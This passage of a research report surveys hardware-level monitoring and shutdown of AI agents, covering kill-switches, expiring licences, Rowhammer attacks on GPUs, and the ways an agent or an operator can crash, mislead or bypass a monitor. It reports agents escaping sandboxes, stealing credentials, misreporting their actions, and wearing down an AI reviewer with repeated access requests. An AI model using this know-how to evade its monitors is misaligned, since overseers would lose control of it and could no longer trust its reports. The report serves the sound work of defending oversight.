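| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for examination |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
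| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so staff must replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation |

Seven administrators control the console. Any three of them can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. This requirement defends against a model that manipulates staff, since three administrators can keep the model confined by refusing. The hypervisor's software can tighten the isolation on its own but never relax it. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline.

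Other measures deal with people and machines outside the server. A model might persuade a technician to open the case or install extra hardware, so the design calls for tamper-evident chips and regular inspections. A Guillotine system also identifies itself in every network connection to warn the other side that it may be dealing with a dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that models cannot cooperate to improve one another.

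*Guillotine* gives sound reasons why the physical separation it proposes would close several known routes of attack, but it is a workshop paper with no prototype or evaluation. The design would also need new processors, and nobody yet knows how fast they would run a large model or what flaws their designers would introduce.

### A stop message for the chip

A much smaller hardware change would let an outside monitor stop a single chip. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) adds a circuit to a graphics processor, and the circuit waits for a 64-byte message. To stop the chip, a trusted monitor outside the machine encrypts the message using ChaCha20-Poly1305. This standard method also attaches a tag, a short code that only a holder of the secret key can compute. The chip stores the same key.

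The circuit monitors the memory bus, the connection that carries data to the chip's memory, at a point beyond the caches. When the message appears on the bus, the circuit checks the tag. It also checks a replay counter so that it can reject a message it has already accepted. Otherwise, someone could record a genuine message and resend it later, perhaps to reverse a stop. If both checks succeed, the circuit disables the chip's computing or slows it down. The circuit has no software interface, so neither the operating system nor the model can command it to switch off.

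Forzani wrote the circuit in the form that engineers use to generate a chip's layout, and added it to two open-source processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests, it authenticated messages correctly, rejected replayed ones and switched states as intended. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the speed of a modern graphics processor. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of such a processor's area. These results are good evidence that the logic works and adds very little delay or area. But TinyGPU and VortexGPU are far simpler than a data-centre accelerator, and a correct design can still fail because of manufacturing problems or physical attacks.

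Delivering the message is harder, because the circuit detects it only if something writes it to the chip's memory. Software on the host would normally do this, and a rogue agent may control that software. Forzani therefore tried to hide the message in ordinary language. The scheme encodes the message's bytes in sentences through the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent what the sentences mean, so decoding the bytes takes a full run of such a model. An agent that skimmed the text would find no 64-byte block to remove.

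Forzani's own analysis found two weaknesses in this scheme. The sentences are odd enough for a statistical test of predictability to detect, and the program that decodes them has a different pattern of activity from normal use of a model. An adversary that looked for either sign could discard the message before the circuit received it. Hiding the message protects it only while the adversary doesn't know the method, but the encryption stays secure even if the method is public.

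Stopping the whole chip also ends every other job on it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to slow down AI work in particular. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre accelerator, and restricted different parts of its memory system. Longer delays in the chip's large shared cache reduced speed by up to 80% while a model was writing its answer, but had a negligible effect while it was reading the prompt. A smaller cache had the opposite effect, reducing speed by up to 80% during reading.

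Throttling is meant to gain time. If an agent's speed depends mainly on how fast its model writes, cutting that speed by 80% would stretch a one-hour break-in to about five hours. Throttling also suits uncertain cases, because a false alarm would slow legitimate work without ending it. But Ma and colleagues leave detecting misbehaviour to others, and they acknowledge that a model or a malicious person may try to intercept or block a trigger sent from outside the chip. Their alternative is a detector on the chip itself, which would need better methods for interpreting a model's internal workings.

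### Permission that runs out

The chip keeps running unless it receives a stop message. The message may not arrive because the adversary blocked it, the network is down, the monitor has failed, or the person who should send it hesitates or is under pressure not to. The chip can't distinguish any of these from a decision that everything is fine.

The alternative is to make the chip stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues for this because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has moved to an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The design puts thousands of small security blocks throughout each accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as routing data one way or the other, and has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched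 on.

To get an allowance, a block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and, if the signature is valid, increases the allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block stops its part of the chip. The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. Unlike Forzani's circuit, the block stores no secret, so an attacker who took the chip apart would not find a key for forging licences.

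Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Using so many blocks is meant to defend against physical attack, because an intruder would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control. Like Guillotine, this design is a proposal, and Petrie reports no working chip.

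An agent can keep running by intercepting a stop message, but if its permission to run expires, intercepting a new licence brings its own shutdown closer. Guillotine's heartbeats work on the same principle over a much shorter period.

The main drawback is that an accident, such as a failed network connection, could also shut down the chips in a hospital's system. Petrie suggests emergency routes such as satellite links, and licences that last for days so that staff have time to restore the connection. But a licence that tolerates a two-day network failure also gives a rogue system two more days. Each licence covers a set number of operations rather than hours, so it would last twice as long on a chip running at half speed.

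The signing keys give their holder great power. Anyone who stole them could authorise chips indefinitely, and destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve each licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier licensing proposal, warned that owners might save up licences and keep running their chips after the authoriser had stopped issuing new ones. It suggested that regulators demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before they issue more.

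A system could sensibly use both methods. A stop message can act within microseconds if it arrives, and an expiring licence limits the damage if it does not. Neither helps if the monitor fails to detect the problem, because the authoriser would have no reason to withhold the next licence.

### BARE-AI and the case for a small monitor

The last design deals with an attack that bypasses permissions. A model's weights are usually too large to store on the processor, so they sit in separate memory chips called DRAM. Rapid, repeated access to one row of DRAM can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Software in another virtual machine on the same server can use this technique, called Rowhammer, without permission to write to the affected memory. A few flips can ruin a model. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, cite an attack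 that changed 13 bits out of 93 million in an image classifier and reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

BARE-AI is a monitor on the accelerator that tries to detect such changes from their effects. Counters in the chip record statistics about each layer's activations, such as how many are close to zero and how widely their values are spread. Beforehand, the developer runs the intact model and stores its normal statistics. In service, a small detector called PULSE compares the current statistics with the stored ones. If it finds an attack, the system looks for layers whose statistics have shifted by more than two standard deviations above the average shift. It then resets any extreme weights in those layers to the layer's normal average.

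BARE-AI's detection accuracy exceeded 97% for conventional image classifiers but ranged from 74% to 95% for language models. Accuracy also depended on which bits the attacker flipped. Computers store a weight much like a number in scientific notation, with digits and an exponent. BARE-AI detected 95–98% of changes to the exponent, which can make a weight enormously larger or smaller. It detected only 70–75% of changes to the digits, with false alarms in 10–15% of cases, but those changes generally do less damage. In a test with image models, it detected a single random flip 91.3% of the time and eight flips 97.4% of the time. It still caught at least 93.8% of attacks on image models when the attackers knew which statistics it monitored and tried to avoid disturbing them.

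BARE-AI repaired language models much less well than image classifiers, so for language models it is better thought of as a way to detect attacks than as a way to undo the damage. An attack with 20 flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 75.3% to 5.2%, and the repair brought it back to 72.5%. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, fell from 67.3% to 22% after 100 flips and recovered only to 27%.

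In the test with random flips, the false alarm rate was between 2.9% and 4.2%. Even at the lower rate, a chip that checked every request would raise about 29 false alarms per thousand, too many for staff to investigate at a busy service.

The accuracy figures also come from a different detector than the one planned for the chip. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy with three machine-learning methods that voted together, and imitated the counters in software on a graphics processor. The chip would instead contain a much smaller neural network trained to reproduce the combined decision. They estimate that this version would need less than 4% extra area, less than 3% extra energy and about 10% more time per request. With only 20 counters, the delay fell to 6.3% and accuracy was 93.6%. One of the most informative measurements was the model's loss, which normally means its error against a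 known correct answer, and a chip in everyday use would not have that answer. Rahaman and colleagues list tests on real hardware as future work.

Rahaman and colleagues' argument about size is useful even if these numbers turn out worse. They argue that an attacker who can flip bits in the weights could not disable the monitor the same way, because the monitor's entire data occupies a few kilobytes and so fits in memory on the processor itself. That memory uses a different type of cell, which Rowhammer does not affect, and ordinary software has no address for it.

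Because the monitor is small, extra protection also adds little overhead. One standard error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5%. The percentage would be the same for the weights, but for the monitor it comes to only a few hundred bytes. Stronger attacks require more check bits. To correct *t* flipped bits in a block of *n* bits, a common family of codes needs up to about *t* × log₂ *n* check bits, so the overhead grows in proportion to the number of flips. This would take a lot of extra memory for tens of millions of weights, but very little for the monitor's few kilobytes. The designers could also build three copies of the detector and take a majority vote, which would add less than 4% to the smallest accelerator they considered. BARE-AI's own overhead depends on the number of layers and counters, not on how many bits an attacker flips.

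Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. Trusted firmware configures the monitor, so an attacker who takes over that firmware can reach the monitor's settings. A malicious circuit added during manufacture could bypass the monitor, and the design does not protect against someone who opens the chip and probes it. But the separation is convincing against a software attacker without those advantages, because it follows from how the two kinds of memory work.

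Anderson wanted a small mechanism so that people could verify all of it, and BARE-AI adds that a small one is also cheap to armour. But BARE-AI's monitor can be small because it only checks whether a model still behaves statistically like the original, and an intact model that steals a credentials file would probably look normal. A monitor that judges an agent's conduct has to interpret language, and a capable language model needs the same bulky DRAM as the model it watches. Sentry is moving in that direction. WWT reports that, by NVIDIA's figures, BlueField-4 has six times the computing power of the previous card, which allows more of the security software to run on it. Each addition may help the card recognise misconduct, but it also enlarges the TCB and makes it harder to verify.

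## Does being out of reach make the monitor reliable against the model?

Sentry's advertised features include "tamper-proof telemetry". The phrase refers to the fact that agents cannot reach the BlueField-4 card on which Sentry runs, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. Much of the case for hardware monitoring depends on the same reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

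1. The model can act only through its own layer of the machine.
2. The monitor lies outside that layer.
3. So the model cannot alter the monitor.
4. So people can rely on the monitor's reports.

The claim that a model can act only through "its own layer" is ambiguous. The layer could mean the part of the machine where the designers put the model, but models have already got out of that part. It could also mean everything the model can reach, including through flaws. The claim is then true by definition, but someone still has to show that the monitor lies outside that layer. Even an unaltered monitor can be unreliable, because it can stop running, or run exactly as designed and reach the wrong verdict.

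### How agents leave their layer

Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's production systems by combining software vulnerabilities with stolen credentials. Fixing every bug in a system would not keep out an agent that has an administrator's password, because the system is working correctly when it accepts that password.

NVIDIA told Reuters that its platform could have prevented the breach, which is partly plausible. OpenShell can keep real credentials outside the sandbox, so the agents would have had fewer to steal. But they first got out through a package server they had permission to use, and a rule that allowed ordinary use of that server would probably have allowed their first steps too.

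The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed vulnerabilities in multiple versions of OpenShell in August, a month before NVIDIA launched the wider platform. Such flaws are normal in new software, and users benefit when a vendor discloses and fixes them, but they mean that any claim about what an agent can reach should be dated.

NVIDIA compares its platform to the browser tab, which confines a web page's code so that people can safely visit pages they do not trust. The comparison is fair, but browser makers have had to keep repairing that boundary. Some attacks on browsers used Rowhammer, the bit-flipping technique that BARE-AI is meant to catch, and did not need a bug in the browser's code.

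### Memory faults in graphics cards

For years Rowhammer was known mainly as a problem in the memory beside a server's main processor. Graphics cards have their own memory, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto, shows that a program running on a card without special permissions can take over the whole host. The program gained root access through an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. On the card itself, it could read cryptographic keys and model weights that belonged to other programs. It also altered code that other models relied on, which reduced their accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

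This worked only with the card's error correction switched off. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in each block of data and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the primary defence, but it slows the card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a stronger attack can defeat error correction. With error correction off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, while the best earlier attack on a graphics card had caused 758. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block, and error correction can miss three. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack again gained root access to the host.

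| Result | Cards |
|---|---|
| Bit flips with error correction off | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 |
| Takeover of the host with error correction on | RTX A6000 |
| No bit flips found | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, RTX 2000–6000 Ada, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30 |

The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, because they rented the other three vulnerable cards from a cloud provider that gave them no option to switch it on.

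These results apply only if the attacker can run its own programs on the card. A model can't do this just by writing text, because the software that serves the model determines which programs the card runs. The agent repairing a software build would probably have no graphics card to use either. But agents that do machine-learning research routinely run their own programs on such cards, and AI companies use many of these agents.

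Error correction also makes the attack harder. With it on, the attack took four days of preparation on the particular card and then less than two minutes to run. Many servers also have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. With the IOMMU on as well, the takeover depended on a rare error in which three bit flips went undetected, and the researchers found only one in the four memory banks they tested.

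There is little evidence about the accelerators that run frontier models. Most of them use high-bandwidth memory, and the A30 was the only card with this memory in the test. The test found no flips on the A30, which might mean that its memory resists Rowhammer or only that this attack was poorly suited to it. Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's security notice suggests several generations of its cards may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which AI companies use heavily. Newer server cards isolate faults better, but Lin and colleagues expect an undetected triple flip to remain exploitable on them if an attacker can cause one.

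According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, NVIDIA now recommends several protections together: switching on error correction, enabling and verifying the IOMMU, using data-centre cards where security matters most, reviewing who shares a card, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. According to the guidance, error correction is not a complete fix, and a driver update alone is not one either, because the fault is in the hardware. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. Given GPUThor, it seems safer to assume that the IOMMU only limits that route.

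The two research teams propose deeper changes. Memory chips could track how often programs access each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before any bits flip, and cryptographic checks could detect changes to critical data. Stronger error correction would also help, but it would take up more memory and might slow the card further. To block the route from the card to the host, Lin and colleagues want NVIDIA's driver to check everything that comes from the card before using it. Any monitor that accepts data from the machine it watches should do the same.

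A takeover of this kind would expose any monitor in the agent program, the operating system or a sandbox on the host, including OpenShell. It would also expose activation probes and reviewer models that share a graphics card with the agent's programs. An attacker might corrupt these probes and reviewer models without taking over the host, since GPUBreach altered other models' code on the card.

A hypervisor is better protected. The researchers demonstrated control of an operating system, so an agent whose programs run inside a virtual machine would gain control of that virtual machine but still need another flaw to reach the hypervisor. Whether TEEs would be reliable against the model is an open question, and Lin and colleagues list confidential computing, which uses TEEs to protect programs, as an unknown.

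Monitors with their own processors and memory, such as Sentry's card, the management firmware and equipment outside the server, would remain out of an agent's reach. BARE-AI's on-chip monitor, whose memory Rowhammer does not affect, would too. Root access might still let an agent falsify evidence that Sentry's card collects from the host. The research therefore supports putting monitors on separate hardware rather than on the host.

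### A monitor that stops running

An attacker who cannot change a monitor may still be able to crash it. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA program that reads the temperature, workload, power use and errors of a server's graphics processors and publishes them over the network. In 2026 Lava, a security company, found that outsiders could crash it without logging in, by making it run out of memory. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and published a security bulletin in July, as Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports.

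Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the program to the internet. Together they reported over 12,000 graphics processors, worth an estimated $100 million. About a quarter also exposed the feature that made the crash possible. The servers' operators had contributed to the problem by putting a monitoring service on the public internet, but Lava reproduced the flaw in NVIDIA's official version with default settings. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw, and current versions leave the vulnerable feature off by default.

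The flaw in DCGM Exporter shows that a monitor that answers network requests can fail even if nobody can alter its code or readings. It is not evidence against separate hardware, because DCGM Exporter runs on the host. Moving the monitor to its own card would not have fixed the flaw, although a crash there would have been less likely to slow the host's other work. The flaw also comes at a bad time, because NVIDIA tells administrators to watch memory errors for signs of GPUThor, and DCGM Exporter is one of the tools that report errors. Lin and colleagues add that the error counts are also incomplete.

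Memory faults can stop a monitor more directly. On the A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error killed every program on the card, which stayed unusable until someone reset it. The researchers estimate that, at typical cloud recovery times, this would take the card out of service for 5.5 hours a day, along with any reviewer model running on it.

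The consequences of a monitor crash depend on what the agent can do while the monitor is down. If the monitor only receives a copy of the agent's traffic, the agent carries on unobserved. When the traffic has to pass through the monitor, as it does with Sentry, a crash can cut the agent off from its model. Stopping the agent is safer, but it lets anyone who can crash the monitor halt the company's work, and staff may be tempted to build a way around the monitor. Guillotine is designed to take the machine offline if the monitor crashes.

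### A monitor that reads what the model wrote

Even if the model cannot cross the boundary and the monitor keeps running, the monitor's verdict can be wrong. The risk depends on what the monitor examines. A power meter measures electricity, which a model can influence only by doing more or less work, but a monitor that judges an agent's conduct has to read the agent's commands, reasoning and requests, which the agent can write to mislead it.

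*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common for a language model to monitor an agent by reviewing its actions, its written reasoning or both. The agent can then influence the monitor's verdict through the text it writes. This influence can't be removed entirely, because the monitor needs that text as evidence. Running the monitor on separate hardware doesn't change this, and would not have helped the monitors that missed Anthropic's incident with the malicious Python package.

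NVIDIA's test of OpenShell gives a rough idea of how often such a monitor makes mistakes under pressure. An agent in OpenShell can propose that it get more access than its current policy allows, and in the test an AI reviewer approved or rejected these proposals. Challenger agents tried to get permission to write to a protected repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Biometric Update reports that the reviewer made 416 decisions in twelve sessions totaling nine hours. It mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that included write authority, but OpenShell's fixed check on policies rejected the result before it took effect.

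One mistake in 416 decisions is a rate of 0.24%, but with a single error to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.3%. Even at 0.24%, an agent that keeps asking is likely to get a mistaken approval eventually. If each decision carries an independent chance *p* of a mistaken approval, the chance of at least one in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1/416, this passes 50% after about 290 decisions, or a little over six hours at the pace of the test. The real odds could be better or worse, because some of the 416 decisions may have been easy and an agent that learns from each refusal would not be making independent attempts.

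The result is encouraging for the combination of a reviewer and a fixed check, but it is weaker evidence about the check itself than it may seem, because the check had to stop only one mistaken approval. If the check rejected the policy for granting write access to the repository, it would presumably do the same next time, but if it rejected the policy for being malformed, a well-formed proposal with the same content might have passed.

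### Why fixed rules and judges fail differently

A fixed rule gives the same result however an agent words its request. An operator can also check a rule in advance, sometimes by mathematical proof. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes NVIDIA's work on using logic to check changes to an agent's permissions, which follows earlier work on access policies at Amazon's cloud business. One check, called a containment query, looks for any action that a proposed policy would permit but an approved limit forbids. If the program proves that no such action exists, the result covers every possible request under that policy, whereas the 416 decisions were only a sample of what the reviewer might do.

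But the proof covers only the policy as written. It does not show that the software enforcing the policy has no bugs, or that the approved limit was sensible. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that organisations deploying agents have to write their own rules, and that the platform will not automatically stop a model from being deceitful or making mistakes. If a rule's author did not foresee a case, the rule fails every time that case comes up. For example, a company that lets its build agent upload logs to a debugging service has also given it somewhere to send a credentials file, and the agent can use that route repeatedly until someone changes the rule.

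An interpretive judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw. For example, it might flag passwords in a build log even if no rule mentions them. But its errors are hard to predict because they depend on wording and context, so two requests for the same access can get different answers. It is also harder for people to check. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

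Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge would remove one way for the agent to influence the judge, but it would also remove evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. This trend is a problem for hardware monitoring because many of the deeper positions give a monitor no access to the reasoning.

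It makes sense to use both methods and apply the fixed rules last. The judge can then refuse a request that the rules would allow, but it cannot approve one that they forbid. In NVIDIA's test, this order made the judge's mistake harmless. It helps only with harms that the rules cover. If the judge had wrongly allowed an agent to read a confidential file that no rule protected, nothing would have caught the error.

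### What placement does secure

A monitor on separate hardware can keep records that the model cannot edit, as long as the boundary holds. OpenShell logs every attempted outbound connection with its destination, the program that made it and whether the policy allowed it, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026). That log is on the host, where an agent with root access might change it. A card in the path of the traffic can record the destination, time and size of each connection without depending on the host to store them.

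Such a record is useful even if no monitor interpreted it correctly at the time. NVIDIA notes that some of the agents that broke out of test environments misreported their actions. If the build-repair agent reports only that the build now works, an investigator can compare that report with the card's record of about 6 kilobytes going to an address unrelated to the build. The agent cannot erase the transfer from the record, although the record does not establish why the agent sent the data.

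Placement also secures limits that need no interpretation, such as a short list of permitted addresses. A card or a separate device can also cap how much data leaves. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap is 1 gigabyte a day, copying them out through that link would take about 1,000 days, which gives even slow investigators time to notice. The device only has to count bytes, so encrypting the data would not help the agent get around the cap.

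The same cap would not protect the credentials file, because more than 160,000 transfers of 6 kilobytes fit into a gigabyte. The most dependable way to protect small secrets is to keep them where the agent cannot read them. If OpenShell had held the cloud credentials outside the sandbox and used them on the agent's behalf, the agent would have had no file to copy.

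## What can the machine's operator do to a monitor inside it?

Keeping the cloud credentials outside the sandbox stops the build-repair agent from copying them, but the company's administrators can still read them and change the rule that keeps the agent away. A company that worries only about its agents has no reason to object, since somebody has to set the rules. The administrators' powers become a problem when others worry about the operator.

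Suppose a company has promised a regulator not to train models above a certain size. Its servers contain a monitor that should report any violation, and nobody outside the company checks it. The company can defeat the monitor with powers that every operator has, mostly without exploiting any flaw.

### What the operator controls

Anderson required a monitor to be tamper-proof, always in force and small enough to verify. The operator can use any of its ordinary powers to make the monitor fail at least one of these requirements.

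| The operator controls | How this can weaken the monitor | Requirement it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Permits the forbidden activity, or exempts a program from inspection | Always in force |
| Firmware updates | Replace the monitor, or add code that nobody outside the vendor has examined | Tamper-proof; small enough to verify |
| Administrator accounts | Allow staff to stop the monitor or change its settings | Tamper-proof |
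| Wiring | Takes traffic around the monitor | Always in force |
| Power | Switches the monitor off, or restarts it at a convenient moment | Always in force |
| Destination of the logs | Lets staff edit, delete or withhold the records | Tamper-proof, if the records count as part of the monitor |

Policy is probably the easiest of these to abuse because, as NVIDIA explains in ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, operators write it themselves. A permissive policy doesn't damage the monitor, which still enforces it exactly. But under Anderson's rule about exceptions, an exempt training program would be part of the security mechanism, and such a program is neither tamper-proof nor small.

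An operator can also change much of what a monitor does through its settings. NVIDIA's service guide for Argus, the program on NVIDIA's card that reads the host's memory, says the administrator sets the time between scans, the maximum number of processes tracked, which programs count as authorised and whether Argus collects events at all. These settings have honest uses, because scanning everything all the time would take too many resources. But a company could also add its secret training program to the authorised list, which should stop Argus from flagging it as unknown.

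Updates are harder to abuse because vendors normally sign their firmware, and the hardware refuses to start code without a valid signature. But Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) point out that a signature check at startup does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw while the firmware is running. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* describes how Lyakhov and Michael bypassed the startup check itself on a BlueField-3, the generation before Sentry's card, and built the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that loads before the card's operating system. An operator could look for similar flaws in its own cards.

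Administrator accounts make such effort mostly unnecessary. The BlueField card that the monitor runs on has its own management controller, and NVIDIA's manual (2026) covers the controller's passwords, its firmware updates and how to reset the card. Anyone with those passwords can restart the card, whatever the monitor has found.

An even simpler method is for the operator to train the model on servers that have no monitor, since a monitor inside one machine cannot report what happens in another. The operator could also switch off the card's power, but this is cruder, and it would interrupt the agents' work if their traffic has to cross the card.

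Anderson's requirements apply less neatly to the logs, because those requirements concern the check itself rather than its record. A regulator, though, needs the monitor mainly for its logs. Argus can send its findings to another machine, but this feature is off by default, and the administrator chooses the destination. The administrator also decides where the local log files go and how many to keep. A tamper-evident log would reveal edited entries, but only to someone who received the log.

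### What "independent of the host" means

NVIDIA and the press often describe these monitors as independent. OODA Loop's *NVIDIA Introduces DOCA Argus to Bring Real-Time Threat Detection to AI Infrastructure* (2025) reported that Argus runs independently of the host, without relying on its resources. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) quotes NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano as saying that Sentry "independently monitors and contains suspicious behavior". "Independent" here refers to the card's separate hardware, which an intruder who takes over the host's operating system does not automatically control.

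How much this helps depends on who administers the host and who administers the card. When a cloud provider rents out a whole server, the tenant runs the host and the provider runs the card, so the monitor is effectively independent of the tenant. An AI company that runs its own agents on its own servers usually administers both. Its monitor is independent of the agents, but the company controls it as completely as it controls the host.

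A company can divide these powers among its staff, for example by giving the engineers who run the agents no accounts on the card and sending the logs to a server that only the security team administers. This would make it harder for one engineer to hide a mistake or for a thief with one stolen password to silence the monitor. It would not help against an instruction from management, because both teams work for the same people.

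NVIDIA does not claim to have solved the problem of protecting a monitor from the machine's operator. It describes OpenShell's security policies as "out of reach of the agent", and another of its posts explains how to steer an agent towards what the operator intends. The threat NVIDIA names for the platform is a rogue agent, and a customer is unlikely to buy a monitor it cannot configure. A regulator would be wrong to assume that a monitor independent of the host is also independent of the host's owner.

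### Reading memory from a separate card

The monitor has to interpret the host's memory, which the operator controls, so the operator could influence the monitor's findings without touching the card, a problem that predates AI agents.

Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) built Copilot, a monitor to find rootkits, which are programs that intruders install to hide their presence after taking control of a machine. The more sophisticated rootkits alter the kernel. Any detector on the same machine has to get its information through that kernel, so it may receive false answers. Copilot avoided the kernel by using a small computer on an expansion card to read the host's memory directly. At regular intervals it hashed the kernel's code and the table that directs programs' requests to the right kernel functions, then compared the results with hashes taken when the machine was presumably clean.

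Copilot detected all 12 rootkits in its tests within 30 seconds of installation. Checking every 30 seconds reduced a busy web server's throughput by less than 1%, while checking continuously reduced it by 13.5%. The detection result is fairly strong because these were real rootkits from the internet, but they were not designed to evade a card.

Petroni and colleagues also say that an independent card must not rely on the host to reach memory, translate addresses or keep logs, and must have its own channel for reports. Copilot sent its reports over a separate cable to a laptop, the admin station. If an intruder switched off the host or disabled the card, the reports would stop and the laptop could alert someone. The person at the laptop also judged whether each change to the kernel was legitimate. Copilot was built to help the genuine administrator detect an intruder who had stolen an administrator's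 powers over the host.

The design still depended on the host in several ways. Copilot took its reference hashes from the host's own memory, so if someone had altered the kernel before setup, Copilot would have accepted the altered version as normal. Petroni and colleagues recognised this and suggested computing the hashes from the original installation disc, but the kernel changes parts of itself during startup and no longer matches the disc exactly. Copilot also relied on the host's tables to locate data in memory, and it could not pause the host's processor or examine its registers, which hold the values in current use.

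Later designs also used a separate processor. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used an Intel coprocessor instead of an added card (*A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*). Kinebuchi, Butt and colleagues gave the monitor its own processor core with a small private memory, similar to Guillotine's arrangement (*Ensuring System Integrity using Limited Local Memory*, 2011). They noted that such a monitor's security still depends on the hardware, the firmware and loader that start the machine, and the monitor's own software at startup. The operator installs or updates nearly all of these.

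### When the kernel misleads the monitor

In *SoK* (2014), Jain, Baig and colleagues surveyed 12 years of work on inspecting an operating system from outside, mostly from a hypervisor. They concluded that researchers had been using "semantic gap" for two different problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of turning raw memory into a list of processes, files and connections when the kernel is benign, which they considered largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the same task when the kernel may be hostile, which they considered an open problem. Every solution they surveyed assumed that the operating system was benign, at least at the start.

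A compromised kernel may present misleading data structures. For instance, it might keep a process running but leave it out of the list that the monitor reads, or arrange its data differently from how the monitor expects. The monitor would then read every byte correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

The survey found defences against such tricks. Each relies on assumptions that are reasonable when the adversary is an intruder, but an operator can break them all.

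| Defence | What it assumes | How an operator could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent changes to the kernel's code while it runs | The code was clean at the start | Start with an altered kernel |
| Protect the kernel's links to its own functions, or load only approved extensions | The administrator can recognise a trustworthy extension | Approve a dishonest one |
| Scan memory for contradictions between the kernel's records | Defenders know which contradictions matter, and changes last until the next scan | Choose when the scans happen |
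| Stop intruders from redirecting the kernel, so that its data keep the expected layout | The kernel behaves the same way during setup and afterwards | Change the kernel after setup |

A monitor that scans at intervals can be evaded between scans, even without the operator's help. Jain and colleagues cite a system that ran a 50-millisecond scan every five seconds to keep overhead down to 1%, so it was not scanning 99% of the time. Petroni and colleagues had proposed scanning at random intervals to make evasion less reliable. Jain and colleagues were more interested in hardware that continuously monitors the memory bus, and in small changes to the operating system that would provide evidence a monitor could check.

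Chevalier and colleagues took a similar approach with firmware. They added code to the software on the main processor so that it reports its actions to a separate coprocessor, which leaves the monitor with less to infer. This seems a clear improvement against an intruder who arrives later. An operator who can change the software could remove the added code, but the missing messages would warn anyone outside who was expecting them.

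Argus still depends on the host, as Copilot did, because its map of the kernel comes from the host. Under NVIDIA's setup guide, the administrator generates the map by running a script on the monitored machine, then copies it to the card. Argus scans without the host's help, but it uses that map to interpret what it finds.

Argus reads bytes without going through the kernel, but it relies on a map of the kernel to interpret them. The guide's claim that Argus delivers a "ground-truth view" of what is running is therefore true of the bytes, but Argus could misinterpret them if the map is wrong. If the host was clean during setup, the map is probably sound, and Argus's alerts for hidden processes suggest that it does more than read a single list. An honest operator could reduce the risk further by preparing the map on a separate clean machine. That precaution doesn't protect against a dishonest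 operator, who would be the one preparing the map.

### A good place to attack from

A card that can read all of a server's memory is also useful to an attacker. Argus reads memory through direct memory access, which can also write to it. Lyakhov and Michael, of the hardware security company Eclypsium, took over the BlueField-3 and showed that they could attack the host's memory from the card. In October 2026, Eclypsium took the idea further by changing an AI model's answers.

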